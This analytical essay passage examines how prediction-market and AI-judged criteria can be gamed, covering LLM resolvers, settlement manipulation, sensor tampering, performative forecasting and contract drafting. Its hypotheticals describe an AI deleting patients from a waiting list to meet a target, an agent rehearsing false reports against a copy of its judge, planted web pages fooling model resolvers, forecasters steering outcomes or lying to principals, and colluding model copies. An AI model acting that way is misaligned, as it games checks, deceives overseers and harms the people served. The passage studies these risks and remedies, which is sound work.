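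Even a secure vote needs voters who are willing to check the answer. Liu and colleagues propose a fixed reward for each market, shared among voters according to their stake. They estimate that if checking a question costs a voter one dollar on average, a reward of about 120 dollars would be enough for 99% of the markets that have sufficient stake. If checking costs four dollars, the reward would be about 480 dollars, which is still less than one forfeited bond.

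The rewards are this low because one or a few large voters can often provide enough stake. So the proposal does little to spread power. Its safety depends almost entirely on taking the stake of anyone who votes for a false answer.

### Reviewing the vote afterwards

Somebody has to establish that the winning answer was false before that stake can be taken. Liu and colleagues give this job to a trusted reviewer, such as a panel, who acts only when asked. Traders are paid as soon as the vote settles the market, but the voters' stake stays locked for a period in which anyone who thinks the result was wrong can post a bond and ask for a review. If the reviewer agrees, the voters who supported the false answer lose their stake, which goes towards compensating the people they harmed.

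The review doesn't reverse the ruling. In the example, the group would keep its million dollars from the market but lose at least 970,000 dollars of stake, so it would have gained nothing. Paying traders without waiting for a possible review lets them use their money sooner. But the false answer stays in the record, which matters to anyone who uses the market's history to train or test forecasters.

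The proof of security assumes that somebody requests a review of every corrupted vote and that the reviewer always decides correctly. The second assumption could fail, because an attacker could also try to bribe or persuade the reviewer. Liu and colleagues would also send a market straight to the reviewer if its required stake exceeded everything the voters had. The markets with the most money at risk would then depend on a trusted official, much as all Kalshi markets do.

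The proposal also requires each question to have one correct answer. Liu and colleagues accept that it doesn't apply to ambiguous markets, such as those about the suit and the Strategy sale. Taking somebody's stake for a reasonable reading of "suit" would punish an honest opinion. The proposal would have helped in the minerals market, where the facts were clear.

### Language models as resolvers

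Language models don't hold tokens or place bets of their own, so they might avoid some of these conflicts. Wen and colleagues gave five models the rules of 259 disputed Polymarket questions that had since been settled. They told the models to search the web only for information from before UMA's decision, asked each model three times and took its most common answer.

DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with UMA on 232 of the questions, or 89.6%. Qwen Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did almost as well, while the weakest of the five, a search version of GPT-4o, agreed on 71.4%. All the questions had been disputed, so this was a harder test than a typical set of markets.

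However, Wen and colleagues treated UMA's ruling as the truth, so a model that gave the right answer in a case like the minerals market would have been marked wrong. If UMA was wrong in 5% of these disputes, a model that agreed with it 89.6% of the time could have been right anywhere from 84.6% to 94.6% of the time. To narrow this range, someone would have to examine the 27 questions on which DeepSeek and UMA disagreed. A model could also have predicted the vote from what traders and voters were writing, without judging the question for itself.

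Wen and colleagues also tested whether models could predict from questions' rules which ones people would later dispute. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers conclude that clear wording isn't decisive and that disputes come mainly from events. The second conclusion is plausible, since nobody could have known that Zelensky would wear that jacket. But the models' low accuracy is only weak evidence that wording doesn't matter, because they may just be bad at spotting unclear wording.

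#### Voting and debate

Kota tested whether several models together would do better than one on 1,189 Kalshi questions, treating Kalshi's own rulings as the correct answers. Three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, received the same set of up to ten web sources for each question. Individually, they were right between 81.2% and 82.4% of the time. A vote weighted by each model's confidence was right 83.4% of the time. Answering No to every question would have scored 59%.

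The improvement was small because the models tended to make the same mistakes. If three models were each right 82% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 91% of the time. But when the DeepSeek model was wrong, Meta's was also wrong 77% of the time. Adding voters, whether models or people, helps much less when they make the same mistakes.

In another version, the models read each other's reasoning and could change their answers before the final vote. Accuracy fell to 76.1%, which Kota attributes to wrong but persuasive models that led others to abandon correct answers.

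Kota's experiment shows that this setup did badly, but it is poor evidence that debate itself was responsible. The models changed only 88 of 3,567 answers, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better. A net loss of two answers can't explain why the group got 87 fewer questions right than the weighted vote. Much of the gap was there before the debate began. When all three models agreed in the first round, they were right 80.2% of the time, compared with 88.3% when they agreed in the version without debate. The first round was supposed to work the same way as that version, but it used different prompts, which may have caused some of the loss.

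#### Settling only the easy questions

Kota's most useful finding is that the models' agreement and confidence help identify which questions to leave to a person. When the models disagreed, the majority was right only 57.8% of the time. When all three agreed and their average confidence was above the median, they were right 97.9% of the time. These unanimous, high-confidence cases made up 47% of the total, so a platform could settle nearly half of its questions automatically and send the rest to its staff.

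The real figure would probably be a little lower, because Kota chose the confidence cut-off using the same questions used to measure its accuracy. The weighted vote was right on 93% of sports questions, but only 66% of cryptocurrency questions and 58% of company questions.

Agreement among models doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live* that season. He did, but none of the ten sources mentioned him, and all three models answered No. Another was whether the S&P 500 share index would pass a certain level. The sources contained only old forecasts, and the models again answered No, treating the lack of a report as evidence that it hadn't happened. Kota had required them to choose Yes or No, whereas UMA's bot can answer "too early" when it lacks evidence.

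### When the agent can practise against the judge

These accuracy figures come from questions that nobody had designed to fool the models. An agent whose reward depends on the ruling has a reason to look for cases the judge gets wrong.

Kota's models were unanimous and confident on 563 questions and got about 12 of them (2.1%) wrong. Suppose the clinic's AI has to convince a similar judge that the list is below 100 when it isn't. It writes many versions of its report and tests each one on a private copy of the judge. If each version had an independent 2.1% chance of working, the AI would have about an 88% chance of finding one that worked in 100 tries. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, and some false claims might never work, but a capable agent would learn from each failure.

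A consistent judge is easier to practise against. Qwen Max gave the same answer all three times on 96% of questions, which Wen and colleagues count in its favour. But if an agent has access to the same model, a trick that works in private will probably work again when the judge decides the real outcome, whereas a trader has no copy of UMA's voters to practise on.

Using several models helps less if they all read the same sources. Kota points out that a misleading web page planted by an attacker would reach every model. If it convinced only two of the three, their disagreement would send the question to a person. If it convinced all three, the system could settle the question without human review. An attacker would therefore aim for unanimous and confident errors, which are rare in ordinary use but which no person checks.

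The attacker may not need to plant anything. Kota's models tended to treat missing reports as No, so somebody who wanted a No could delay an announcement until after the ruling.

Liu and colleagues' condition suggests why this matters. A model has no stake to lose, so a false ruling costs only as much as producing evidence that fools it. A convincing fake web page might cost a few hundred dollars, against a profit of 970,000 in the earlier example. An operator could add a bond or a later review, but the penalty would have to fall on whoever supplied the evidence, who may be hard to identify.

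Biddulph and Carroll saw optimised instructions exploit a grader by leading a model to hide its flaws, though no money was involved. Kota didn't test market resolvers against this kind of pressure, but proposes planting increasing numbers of false documents among the sources and measuring how quickly accuracy falls and how often disagreement between the models reveals the attack.

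## Changing the measured event instead of serving the goal

If an agent can make the criterion come true, it doesn't need to persuade a judge or buy votes. The clinic's AI makes it come true by deleting 60 patients, and neither a clearer definition of "waiting" nor a more careful official would prevent that.

Suppose a trader holds $N$ contracts that each pay one dollar, and could raise the chance of winning by $\Delta$ at a cost of $C$, which includes the risk of punishment. Interfering with the event pays on average if

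$$N\Delta>C.$$

For a question about an earthquake, $\Delta$ is zero, so the size of the bet doesn't matter. But prediction markets now list many events that one person can change, sometimes for almost nothing.

### The last ten seconds of a bitcoin bet

Since 12 February 2026, Polymarket has run a new bitcoin contract every five minutes. "Up" pays one dollar if the price at the end is at least as high as at the start. The wording leaves little to dispute, and a program settles the contract using a price that the data service Chainlink combines from many exchanges. However, traders can also buy and sell bitcoin itself, which moves that price.

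Suppose a trader holds 20,000 Up contracts with ten seconds left, and bitcoin is slightly below its starting price. She pushes the price up by buying $2 million of bitcoin, then sells it after the contract settles. If she loses 0.05% on the round trip, the push costs her $1,000. If it raises her chance of winning by 30 percentage points, it earns her $6,000 on average.

The figures above are invented, but Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found signs of the same tactic on a large scale. They measured the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, in the ten seconds before each contract closed. The imbalance rose by about 50% after the five-minute contract launched. In the roughly 6% of contracts that were nearly even just before the close, the rise was 3.9 times as large as in the rest. The price then partly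 reversed within ten seconds, whereas a move caused by real news would tend to last.

Dai and colleagues ranked five-minute periods by how unusual their late trading was and classed the top tenth, about 1,600 periods, as manipulated. Normally, a side with a 90% to 100% chance of winning just before the close lost only 1% of the time. In the periods classed as manipulated, it lost 34% of the time when the late orders ran against it. This is weaker evidence of intent than it looks, because a large order moves the price whatever the reason for it, so selecting the periods with the largest late orders will turn up more upsets.

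An innocent explanation is hedging. A firm that has sold Up contracts loses money if bitcoin rises, so it might buy bitcoin to offset the loss. Dai and colleagues reply that a hedger would build up its position gradually and would have almost nothing to hedge once a contract was nearly decided. The first point isn't decisive, because a nearly even contract becomes more sensitive to the bitcoin price as time runs out, so a hedger might also trade heavily at the end.

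The study also identifies likely manipulators by their profits. Over two months, 821 of about 243,000 wallets made $8.2 million in the manipulated periods, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. The 821 broke even in the other periods. Some of them may have been lucky, and public data from Binance don't show who placed the bitcoin orders. Still, manipulation explains better than hedging why the group profited only when there was a late rush of orders.

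Earlier research had found that manipulation did little lasting harm to prediction markets. That research was mostly about people who pushed the contract's price, for example by buying shares in a losing candidate. Better-informed traders can profit by betting against them, which corrects the price, but this doesn't work when the manipulator has changed what the contract will pay.

In Dai and colleagues' model, part of the cost falls on people who buy the contract in good faith. Firms that quote bitcoin prices can't tell whether a late buyer knows something or is only pushing the price up. Once anybody has bought Up, these firms therefore raise the price less in response to late purchases. This slightly lowers the closing price, which hurts everyone who holds Up. Ordinary buyers can't make up for this by pushing the price themselves, as a manipulator can. The model assumes that these firms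 watch every order in both markets, though real firms may not.

#### Longer contracts and averaged prices

One proposed remedy is a longer contract. Polymarket's 15-minute bitcoin contract settled under the same rule, but the late imbalance at its closes rose by only about 7%, with no detectable effect on the price. In a longer contract, ordinary trading has more time to move the price away from its starting point, so a push decides the result less often. If the price moves at random, its typical movement grows with the square root of time, and a push of a given size would decide about 42% fewer 15-minute contracts than five-minute ones. The observed difference is much bigger, so the longer period may not be the whole explanation.

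The other remedy is to settle the market using an average price. Polymarket announced this change on 30 July 2026, two weeks after Bloomberg reported on the study, and since 14 August it has used the average over the last 60 seconds. A push in the final ten seconds now moves the settlement price only a sixth as much. To move it as far as before, the trader in the example would have to buy 12 million dollars' worth of bitcoin. If her effect on the price grows in proportion to her order, she would lose 0.3% of that, or 36,000 dollars, to gain 6,000.

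After the switch, the late rush of orders largely disappeared, and the remaining pushes changed the winner no more often than in normal periods. The 921 wallets that Dai and colleagues had flagged made 7.4 million dollars in the 79 days before the change and 8,000 dollars in the 79 days after it. Profits normally fall in any group chosen for its past success, but luck wouldn't explain why the late rush largely disappeared too. Hedging might explain that, since averaging also makes a contract less sensitive to the price in its last seconds. Whatever the motive, late orders rarely decide the result under the new rule, though they often did under the old one.

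### Words, a news report and a thermometer

Moving the price of bitcoin takes millions of dollars, at least for a few seconds. But some markets depend on things that cost nothing to change, such as what a person says. On 30 October 2025 Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended the company's quarterly results call by reciting "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". Users of Kalshi and Polymarket had bet on which words would come up. Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) puts the market at 84,000 dollars, and Fortune (2025) also reported that the words came from the bets.

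Armstrong could guarantee a Yes for any of those words that nobody had yet said, just by saying it. The words were part of the call, so a resolver had no good reason to rule No. But a trader who had carefully worked out which subjects Coinbase was likely to discuss would have lost because Armstrong read out a list of words at the end.

People can also interfere with the evidence for an event that has already happened. On 10 March 2026 an Iranian missile struck open ground outside the Israeli city of Beit Shemesh, hurting nobody, and the journalist Emanuel Fabian reported the strike for the Times of Israel. Polymarket users had bet more than 14 million dollars on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. Under the market's rule, a missile that Israel had intercepted didn't count, even if pieces of it landed and did damage. Traders who had bet on No would therefore win if the press reported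 that only fragments had fallen.

Fabian (2026) describes what happened next in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill*. Strangers wrote to ask for a correction, and somebody circulated a fake screenshot of him agreeing to one. Another journalist's acquaintance offered the journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian to make the change. Then a man who said the report would cost him and others 900,000 dollars threatened to spend at least as much to "finish" Fabian, and mentioned Fabian's parents and neighbourhood. The Washington Post (2026) reviewed one of the messages. Fabian didn't change the report and went to the police. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved.

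The rule's distinction between a missile and its fragments was reasonable, and no voter had to misread it. The market was vulnerable because so much money depended on a detail that few people had reported, since nobody but the bettors cared much about it. A short report on a missile that hit nobody would normally attract no pressure. Fabian worries that other journalists might accept a share of the winnings.

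Somebody can tamper with the instrument that measures an outcome. Polymarket used to settle bets on the daily high temperature in Paris with readings from a weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the readings jumped unexpectedly by 4 degrees Celsius on the evening of 6 April and by 5 degrees on the evening of 15 April. On the second evening, the readings had peaked at 18.8 degrees and were falling when they rose from 16.9 to 21.9 in 12 minutes. One trader made more than 21,000 dollars by betting that the day's high would not be 18.

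The national weather service, Météo-France, inspected the station and filed a complaint for tampering with an automated data system. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, report that traders had won bets on both spikes. Local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause, according to NPR (2026), and the trader deleted their account. The authorities were still investigating in late April. There is strong evidence of tampering, but not of who did it or how. Suggestions that somebody used a lighter or a hairdryer came from online forums.

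The two markets drew about 1.4 million dollars in bets. If somebody heated the sensor, they could have changed the official high without changing the weather in Paris. Pilots and air traffic controllers use the same readings for take-offs and landings, so the harm could have gone far beyond the losing traders. On 19 April Polymarket switched to data from Le Bourget, another Paris airport. That protects the sensor at Charles de Gaulle, but a trader could try to heat the one at Le Bourget.

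Changing a real event can do more damage than changing the measurement of it. During the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, Polymarket users bet more than a million dollars on questions such as how many acres would burn. Reynolds (2026), in *Polymarket let users bet on wildfires. Lawmakers warn that could spur arson*, reports that nine senators later warned the CFTC that such bets could encourage people to start fires or obstruct firefighters. Their warning isn't evidence that anyone has started a fire to win a bet.

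### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Publishing a forecast can be enough to change the outcome, without any other action by the forecaster. Researchers call this performative prediction. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) give two examples in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. In one, a navigation app recommends the same side road to everybody leaving a concert, so the road fills up and is no longer the fastest. In the other, a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default and so charges more interest, which makes a default more likely.

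Neither prediction involves any attempt to mislead. But a forecaster who knows about this influence, and cares only about the score, may have a reason to exploit it. Imagine a widely read forecaster who publishes a probability $f$ that a particular bank will fail this month. A high forecast frightens depositors into withdrawing their money, so the bank's actual chance of failing is

$$P(f)=0.1+0.8f.$$

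Only one forecast matches the chance of failure it produces. Solving $f=0.1+0.8f$ gives $f=0.5$, so the honest forecast is 50%, with an expected Brier score of 0.25. If the forecaster says 0%, the depositors stay calm, the bank has a 10% chance of failing, and the expected score is 0.1. Saying 100% makes failure 90% likely and gives the same expected score. Both extreme forecasts are wrong by ten percentage points, but they score much better than the honest one because they make the outcome more predictable.

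The forecaster's score is the same whether the bank survives or fails. If the formula were $0.11+0.8f$, a forecast of 0% would score 0.11 and a forecast of 100% would score 0.09. A forecaster who cared only about the score would ruin the bank for a 0.02 improvement.

How strong does the influence have to be? Let $b$ be the slope, meaning how much the true probability rises for each unit rise in the forecast, and keep the honest forecast at 50%. Then $P(f)=\tfrac12+b(f-\tfrac12)$. Substituting this into the expected Brier score, $P(1-f)^2+(1-P)f^2$, and simplifying gives

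$$\tfrac14+(1-2b)\left(f-\tfrac12\right)^2.$$

If $b$ is below one half, the second term is positive for every forecast except 50%, so the honest forecast of 50% scores best. If $b$ is exactly one half, every forecast scores 0.25. If $b$ is above one half, the term is negative for every forecast except 50%, and the score improves as the forecast moves away from 50%. In the bank example $b$ is 0.8, so forecasts of 0% and 100% each score $0.25-0.6\times0.25=0.1$.

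Weaker influence can also reward dishonesty if the honest forecast isn't 50%. With $P(f)=0.1+0.4f$, the honest forecast is about 17% and scores 0.139, which is worse than the 0.1 for saying 0%. The full reversal, in which both extremes beat the honest forecast, requires a slope above one half.

#### How a forecaster might learn to steer

Ordinary retraining wouldn't necessarily teach a forecaster to do this. Suppose a model starts by forecasting a 20% chance of failure for many banks like this one. About 26% of them fail, so its developers retrain it to forecast 26%, after which about 31% fail. With further retraining, the forecasts climb towards 50% and stay there. Kehrenberg and colleagues call such a resting point "performatively stable", and call the forecast with the best score once its own influence is counted "performatively optimal". In this example, the stable forecast is 50% and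 the optimal forecast is either 0% or 100%. Finding the optimal forecast is usually harder, because it requires exploring how the world responds to different forecasts.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists four ways a model could still steer outcomes. It might search through possible predictions and pick the one with the best expected score. Developers might keep whichever of many models scored best, which would favour those that happened to make extreme forecasts. A model trained on historical questions, whose outcomes it could not influence, might behave differently once it detected that people would act on its answers. Developers might also build powerful models by some method other than the usual gradual adjustment.

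All four are possibilities, and nobody appears to have documented a deployed AI system choosing a forecast in order to make it come true. The existing support comes from mathematics and from experiments in toy environments like those Hudson ran. Some AI agents tamper with software tests, which makes it more plausible that a forecaster with enough influence would steer events toward its forecast. But a test file is much easier to understand and change than the behaviour of a bank's depositors.

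Predictions can also influence outcomes unintentionally, which is a more immediate concern. Some American school districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. If the help works, many of these students graduate and the predictions about them turn out to be wrong, which is what the schools wanted. A district that judged the prediction system only by its accuracy might conclude that the system was getting worse.

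### Taking away the reason to steer

One remedy is to ask for a separate forecast for each possible response. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) imagine a government that introduces social distancing whenever a forecaster says a wave of Covid-19 is more than 50% likely. In their simplified example, distancing always prevents the wave, which otherwise always comes. No single forecast can be right, but the forecaster can correctly say that there will be many cases without distancing and few with it.

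This works if the response accounts for all of the forecast's influence on the outcome, and if nothing else affects both the response and the outcome. The bank loan shows how the first condition can fail. The bank can ask for the default risk at each interest rate, which accounts for the effect of charging more. But customers may also change their payment habits to lower their predicted risk, and a forecast that depends only on the interest rate doesn't capture that.

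Even when the conditions hold, the forecaster can still influence which response the principal chooses. Suppose the clinic manager has two plans, one with a 50% chance of getting the list below 100 and one with a 25% chance, and she will pick whichever looks better. An honest forecaster would lead her to the first plan and expect a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who claims that the first plan has only a 20% chance leads her to the second and expects a better score, 0.19. Nobody will catch the lie, because the manager won't try the first plan. Hudson attributes the original version of this example to Othman and Sandholm. They proved that if there is only one forecaster and the principal always picks the best-looking action, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent the problem.

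Boeken and colleagues offer two ways around it. The principal can reward the forecaster partly for how good the result is for her, but she then has to put her goal into a formula, which is the original difficulty. Or she can score only the distance between the forecast and the true probability. The expected Brier score is $(f-P)^2+P(1-P)$, and steering pays by shrinking the second part. If she can observe two independent outcomes under the same forecast, $y_1$ and $y_2$, then

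$$(f-y_1)(f-y_2)$$

averages exactly $(f-P)^2$, and the second part disappears. In the bank example, the honest 50% would score 0 and both extremes would score 0.01. But a bank can't fail twice in the same month, so this method suits repeated events better than one-off ones.

#### Forecasters in competition

Hudson's remedy is to use at least two forecasters and subtract the average of the others' scores from each forecaster's score. The unpredictable part, $P(1-P)$, is the same for everybody and cancels out, so nobody gains from an easier question.

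In the clinic, the manager would ask two forecasters about both plans and believe the more hopeful forecast for each. If one says the first plan has a 20% chance and the other honestly says 50%, she still picks the first plan. The liar's expected Brier score is 0.34, which is 0.09 worse than the honest forecaster's 0.25. If both say 20%, she picks the second plan and they tie, but either could have gained 0.09 by telling the truth. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where no forecaster can do better by changing only their own answers, the principal learns the truth about her best option and takes it.

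The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Real forecasters have different information, and a manager who always believes the more optimistic one will often believe the mistaken one. Hudson shows that with two forecasters she can use the average instead, if her preferences meet a standard consistency condition. If both forecasters are copies of one AI model and share some other aim, they could both understate the first plan and tie at zero. They would also get zero for honesty, so the scoring wouldn't discourage this. In the toy experiments, models trained to compete in this way didn't learn to manipulate the principal. The same training also removed manipulation that a model had already learned, faster and more completely than just taking away the incentive did.

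#### A predictor with no stake

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) want to train a system that has no incentive to choose predictions for their effects. They would train it on a fixed dataset and would not base rewards on anything that happened after someone used a prediction. The data would also separate claims from facts. A newspaper's claim that a bank is sound would enter as "this newspaper said the bank is sound", so that the system would learn to explain what people say instead of imitating them.

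Before releasing an answer, a separate program would use the predictor to estimate how likely the release was to cause specific kinds of harm, and would withhold the answer if the risk was too much higher than that of giving no answer. A harmful answer would pass this check only if the predictor underestimated harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that such patterns are rare among possible predictors and that training wouldn't favour them, since it never rewards predictions for their consequences. From these and other assumptions, they prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

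Turtel and colleagues' forecasting model already met part of this requirement, because it trained on questions that were settled before it answered them. But the rest of the design is still theoretical. Bengio and colleagues list what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but don't give an algorithm for it. They also argue that dangerous predictors are rare, but haven't measured this. The guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse, and it doesn't stop anyone from building the predictor into an agent with its own goals.

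A predictor with no stake in the outcome would still influence it. Suppose a predictor forecasts the chance that a bank will fail. Depositors ignore any forecast below 50%, which leaves the bank with a 10% chance of failing, but they panic at anything higher, which raises the chance to 90%. Forecasts of 10% and 90% would both be honest, and the predictor would have no reason to prefer the one that would probably save the bank. The program that checks for harm might withhold the 90% forecast, but only if its designers had counted a bank failure as a harm.

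## Writing criteria that stay close to the goal

Many of the failures described so far depended on wording the principal could have changed before the agent started. The clinic manager has at least six ways to draft a criterion that stays closer to the goal, each with a drawback.

| Tool | Gap it closes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Define the key terms | "Waiting" could exclude patients with a booked date | Drafting time, and definitions that may conflict |
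| Name a source and a fallback | The list might not appear | Arguments about when the fallback applies |
| Set separate deadlines for the event and its proof | Staff might record a May operation in June | A later payout |
| List the edge cases | Some patients die, move away or have the operation elsewhere | Unlisted cases may look excluded |
| Average over a period | The AI could hide names for one day | The result no longer describes a single date |
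| Use several indicators | The AI could serve one number and neglect the rest | More checking, and more ways for honest work to fail |

A fallback can fail if it applies only when a source disappears. Eastern Air Lines agreed to buy jet fuel from Gulf Oil at a price tied to the listed price of a type of crude oil in a trade publication, Platt's Oilgram. Scott and Triantis (2006), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, explain that after the oil crisis of the 1970s, government regulation stopped the listed price from following the market. The court declined to choose a substitute. A clause about Platt's ceasing publication wouldn't have helped, because Platt's was still publishing a price. Scott and Triantis suggest that the companies could have added "any other appropriate index", but then someone would have had to decide when the old index had failed and which new one was appropriate.

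Separate deadlines would have prevented the dispute over Strategy's bitcoin. The rule could have required a sale by 31 May and evidence of it by 30 June. The market could still have paid out on Yes as soon as the evidence appeared, so only a No payout would have been delayed until the end of June. At an interest rate of 5% a year, that month's delay costs a trader about 42 cents per 100 dollars.

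Edge cases are easy to overlook when a question seems to have only two answers. Steptoe gives the example of the American football players Peyton Manning and Steve McNair, who shared the league's Most Valuable Player award in 2003. A contract on whether Manning would win the award needs a rule for a tie.

Listing edge cases can also create new problems, because courts often assume that a list is complete. Scott and Triantis cite a 1938 Virginia court decision that "any horse, mule, cattle, hog, sheep, or goat" didn't include turkeys. If the manager lists death, a move and an operation elsewhere as the valid reasons for removing a name, a patient who got better may have to stay on the list. She could add "or a similar reason", but the AI could argue about what counts as similar.

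Averaging protects a price from a brief push, as Polymarket's bitcoin contracts showed, and it would also protect the waiting list from names being removed briefly. Suppose the list would otherwise have 130 names every day in June. To bring the month's average below 100, the AI would have to hide every name for at least seven days. But if it permanently deleted 60 names on 31 May, every daily count in June would be 70, and averaging would make no difference.

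### When several indicators help

Using several indicators reduces the influence of each one's errors. In the earlier example of an AI choosing among 1,000 plans, the score was the plan's true value plus an equally variable error, so half of the winning score was error. Suppose the manager instead averages $k$ scores whose errors are independent. The share of the winning score that is real is then

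$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\operatorname{Var}(G)+\operatorname{Var}(\xi)/k}=\frac{k}{k+1},$$

because the two variances are equal. With four scores the share rises from 50% to 80%, and the true value of the chosen plan rises from 2.3 to 2.9.

Errors that the scores share don't average out. If half of each error's variance came from a shared source, four scores would raise the real share to only 62%, and no number of extra scores could raise it above 67%. If the list's length, the average wait and the number of completed treatments all come from records that the AI can edit, one false entry could improve all three. A phone survey by somebody outside the clinic would add more information than a fourth number from the same records.

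The manager also has to decide how to combine the targets. Suppose honest work has a 90% chance of meeting each of five targets, independently. If the AI must meet all five, honest work succeeds only 59% of the time. If it must meet at least four, honest work succeeds 92% of the time, but the AI can still pass while neglecting one target completely.

### Rules and standards

Most of these tools make the criterion more precise, which isn't always an improvement. Legal scholars distinguish a rule, such as "drive no faster than 55 mph", from a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed". *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes them by when somebody decides what the law requires. A legislature fixes the speed limit before anyone drives, whereas a court works out what was reasonable afterwards.

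Rules usually cost more to write than standards but less to interpret and apply, so they are more attractive for situations that come up often. Suppose a study to find the right speed limit for a road costs 100,000 dollars, and each case under a vaguer standard costs an extra 500 dollars to decide. The savings cover the cost of the study after 200 cases. The study is therefore worth doing for a busy motorway, which might produce that many cases in a year, but not for a farm track, which never will.

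A single speed limit also allows some dangerous driving, such as 50 mph on ice, and forbids some safe driving, such as 60 mph on an empty road in good weather. The legislature could reduce these mistakes by adding lower limits for rain and ice. Kaplow therefore treats the amount of detail in a law as a separate choice from whether to write a rule or a standard.

Scott and Triantis apply similar reasoning to contracts. A precise term moves the cost from the dispute to the drafting. The parties always pay for drafting, but they pay for a dispute only if one occurs, and even then they may settle. One review of contracts that public companies had filed with the US securities regulator found the vague term "best efforts" in 627 of them, although economists had predicted that companies would avoid such terms because courts can't verify them.

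Whether precise or vague terms work better depends partly on who will know more. The parties understand their own business when they sign, and a court will know what happened afterwards. Scott and Triantis therefore expect precise terms where the parties' private knowledge matters most, and vague ones where the right measure depends heavily on later events. The court's hindsight is less useful if the agent has to act early, before anybody can predict how the court will rule.

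#### Blurring the target

A precise measure is also easier to game, because the agent knows which number to produce. Scott and Triantis describe a vague term as "blurring the target". Suppose a contractor earns 10,000 dollars for improving the clinic's waiting times. Honest work costs 6,000 dollars and satisfies every sensible measure, while faking any one measure costs 2,000 dollars.

| What the contractor does | Profit if the contract names one measure | Profit if an official later picks one of four |
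|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Fakes one measure | 8,000 | 500 |
| Fakes all four | 2,000 | 2,000 |

When a single measure is known in advance, cheating earns twice as much as honest work. If the official instead picks one of the four measures afterwards, faking one succeeds only a quarter of the time, so honest work earns the most. The manager could deter cheating just as well by writing all four measures into the contract, but someone would then have to check all four every time.

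A court made this kind of choice after the brewer Falstaff bought the Ballantine beer business. Falstaff owed the seller 50 cents for each barrel it sold over six years and had promised its "best efforts" to keep sales high. When the seller sued, the judge compared Falstaff's sales with those of two similar brewers. The contract had named neither brewer, so Falstaff couldn't have prepared for that comparison.

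Baseball clubs have many precise measures of performance but rarely tie pay directly to them. A player with a bonus for home runs might try to hit one when the team needs something else. Scott and Triantis cite the economist Canice Prendergast's observation that bonuses more often depend on being chosen for the All-Star team or as the league's most valuable player. Those honours depend on other people's judgement of the player's whole performance.

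Vagueness also lets the agent do a poor job and then argue for whichever measure makes the job look good, though the other side can argue back. The agent can study past court rulings too. The deterrent in the table depends on the contractor not knowing which measure the official will choose. If the official were an AI model, the contractor could practise on a copy and fake only the measure the model tended to pick.

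### Questions that can be settled and questions that matter

Forecasters face a related trade-off between rigour and relevance. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, a discussion of his forecasting tournaments, Tetlock (2015) said that policymakers care about things like the stability of the eurozone, but that tournament questions can only cover things like Spanish bond yields. He compared this with the joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making* lists relevance, along with cost, as an obstacle to using forecasting methods in practical decisions.

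People may also answer the question that matters instead of the narrower one in the criterion. One tournament question was whether Swiss or French investigators would find polonium, a radioactive poison, in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Some forecasters read it as "Did Israel kill Arafat?", thought the answer was no, and forecast accordingly. The best forecasters considered other ways the polonium could have got there. The investigators did find evidence of polonium, but that didn't settle who was responsible.

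Tetlock proposes using clusters of related questions. Nobody can settle "Will China become more aggressive?", but forecasters can predict clashes around disputed islands, attempts to obstruct the US Navy, and defence spending. Good Judgment, a company that grew out of his research, does the same for businesses. In Luckbox's *Combining related forecasting questions into clusters can reveal bigger-picture insights*, the company gives the example of a question about the average US tariff on Chinese imports, which is easy to settle but too narrow to describe "market conditions" by itself.

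To decide how much an indicator matters, Tetlock suggests asking how likely it would be under each of two rival views. If $A$ and $B$ are the views and $E$ is the event, Bayes' rule says that

$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(B\mid E)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid B)}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose the manager thinks the AI is equally likely to treat patients or delete their names. The list has a 90% chance of falling below 100 names either way, so the ratio is 1 and seeing a list that short would not change her estimate. A rise in operations in the surgeons' own logs might have a 90% chance if the AI treats patients and a 10% chance if it deletes their names. The ratio would then be 9, and seeing the rise would make her 90% confident that the AI had treated patients.

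At the same event, Margaret Levi objected that the questions in a cluster might not add up, since each act by China could be a response to something specific. Her objection matters because events are weaker evidence when they share a cause. Three independent events, each twice as likely if China is becoming more aggressive, would move even odds to 8 to 1, or 89%. If all three came from one quarrel over fishing rights, they might count for little more than a single event, which would raise the probability to only 67%. Tetlock agreed that a cluster doesn't prove the larger claim and said it only tips the debate one way or the other.

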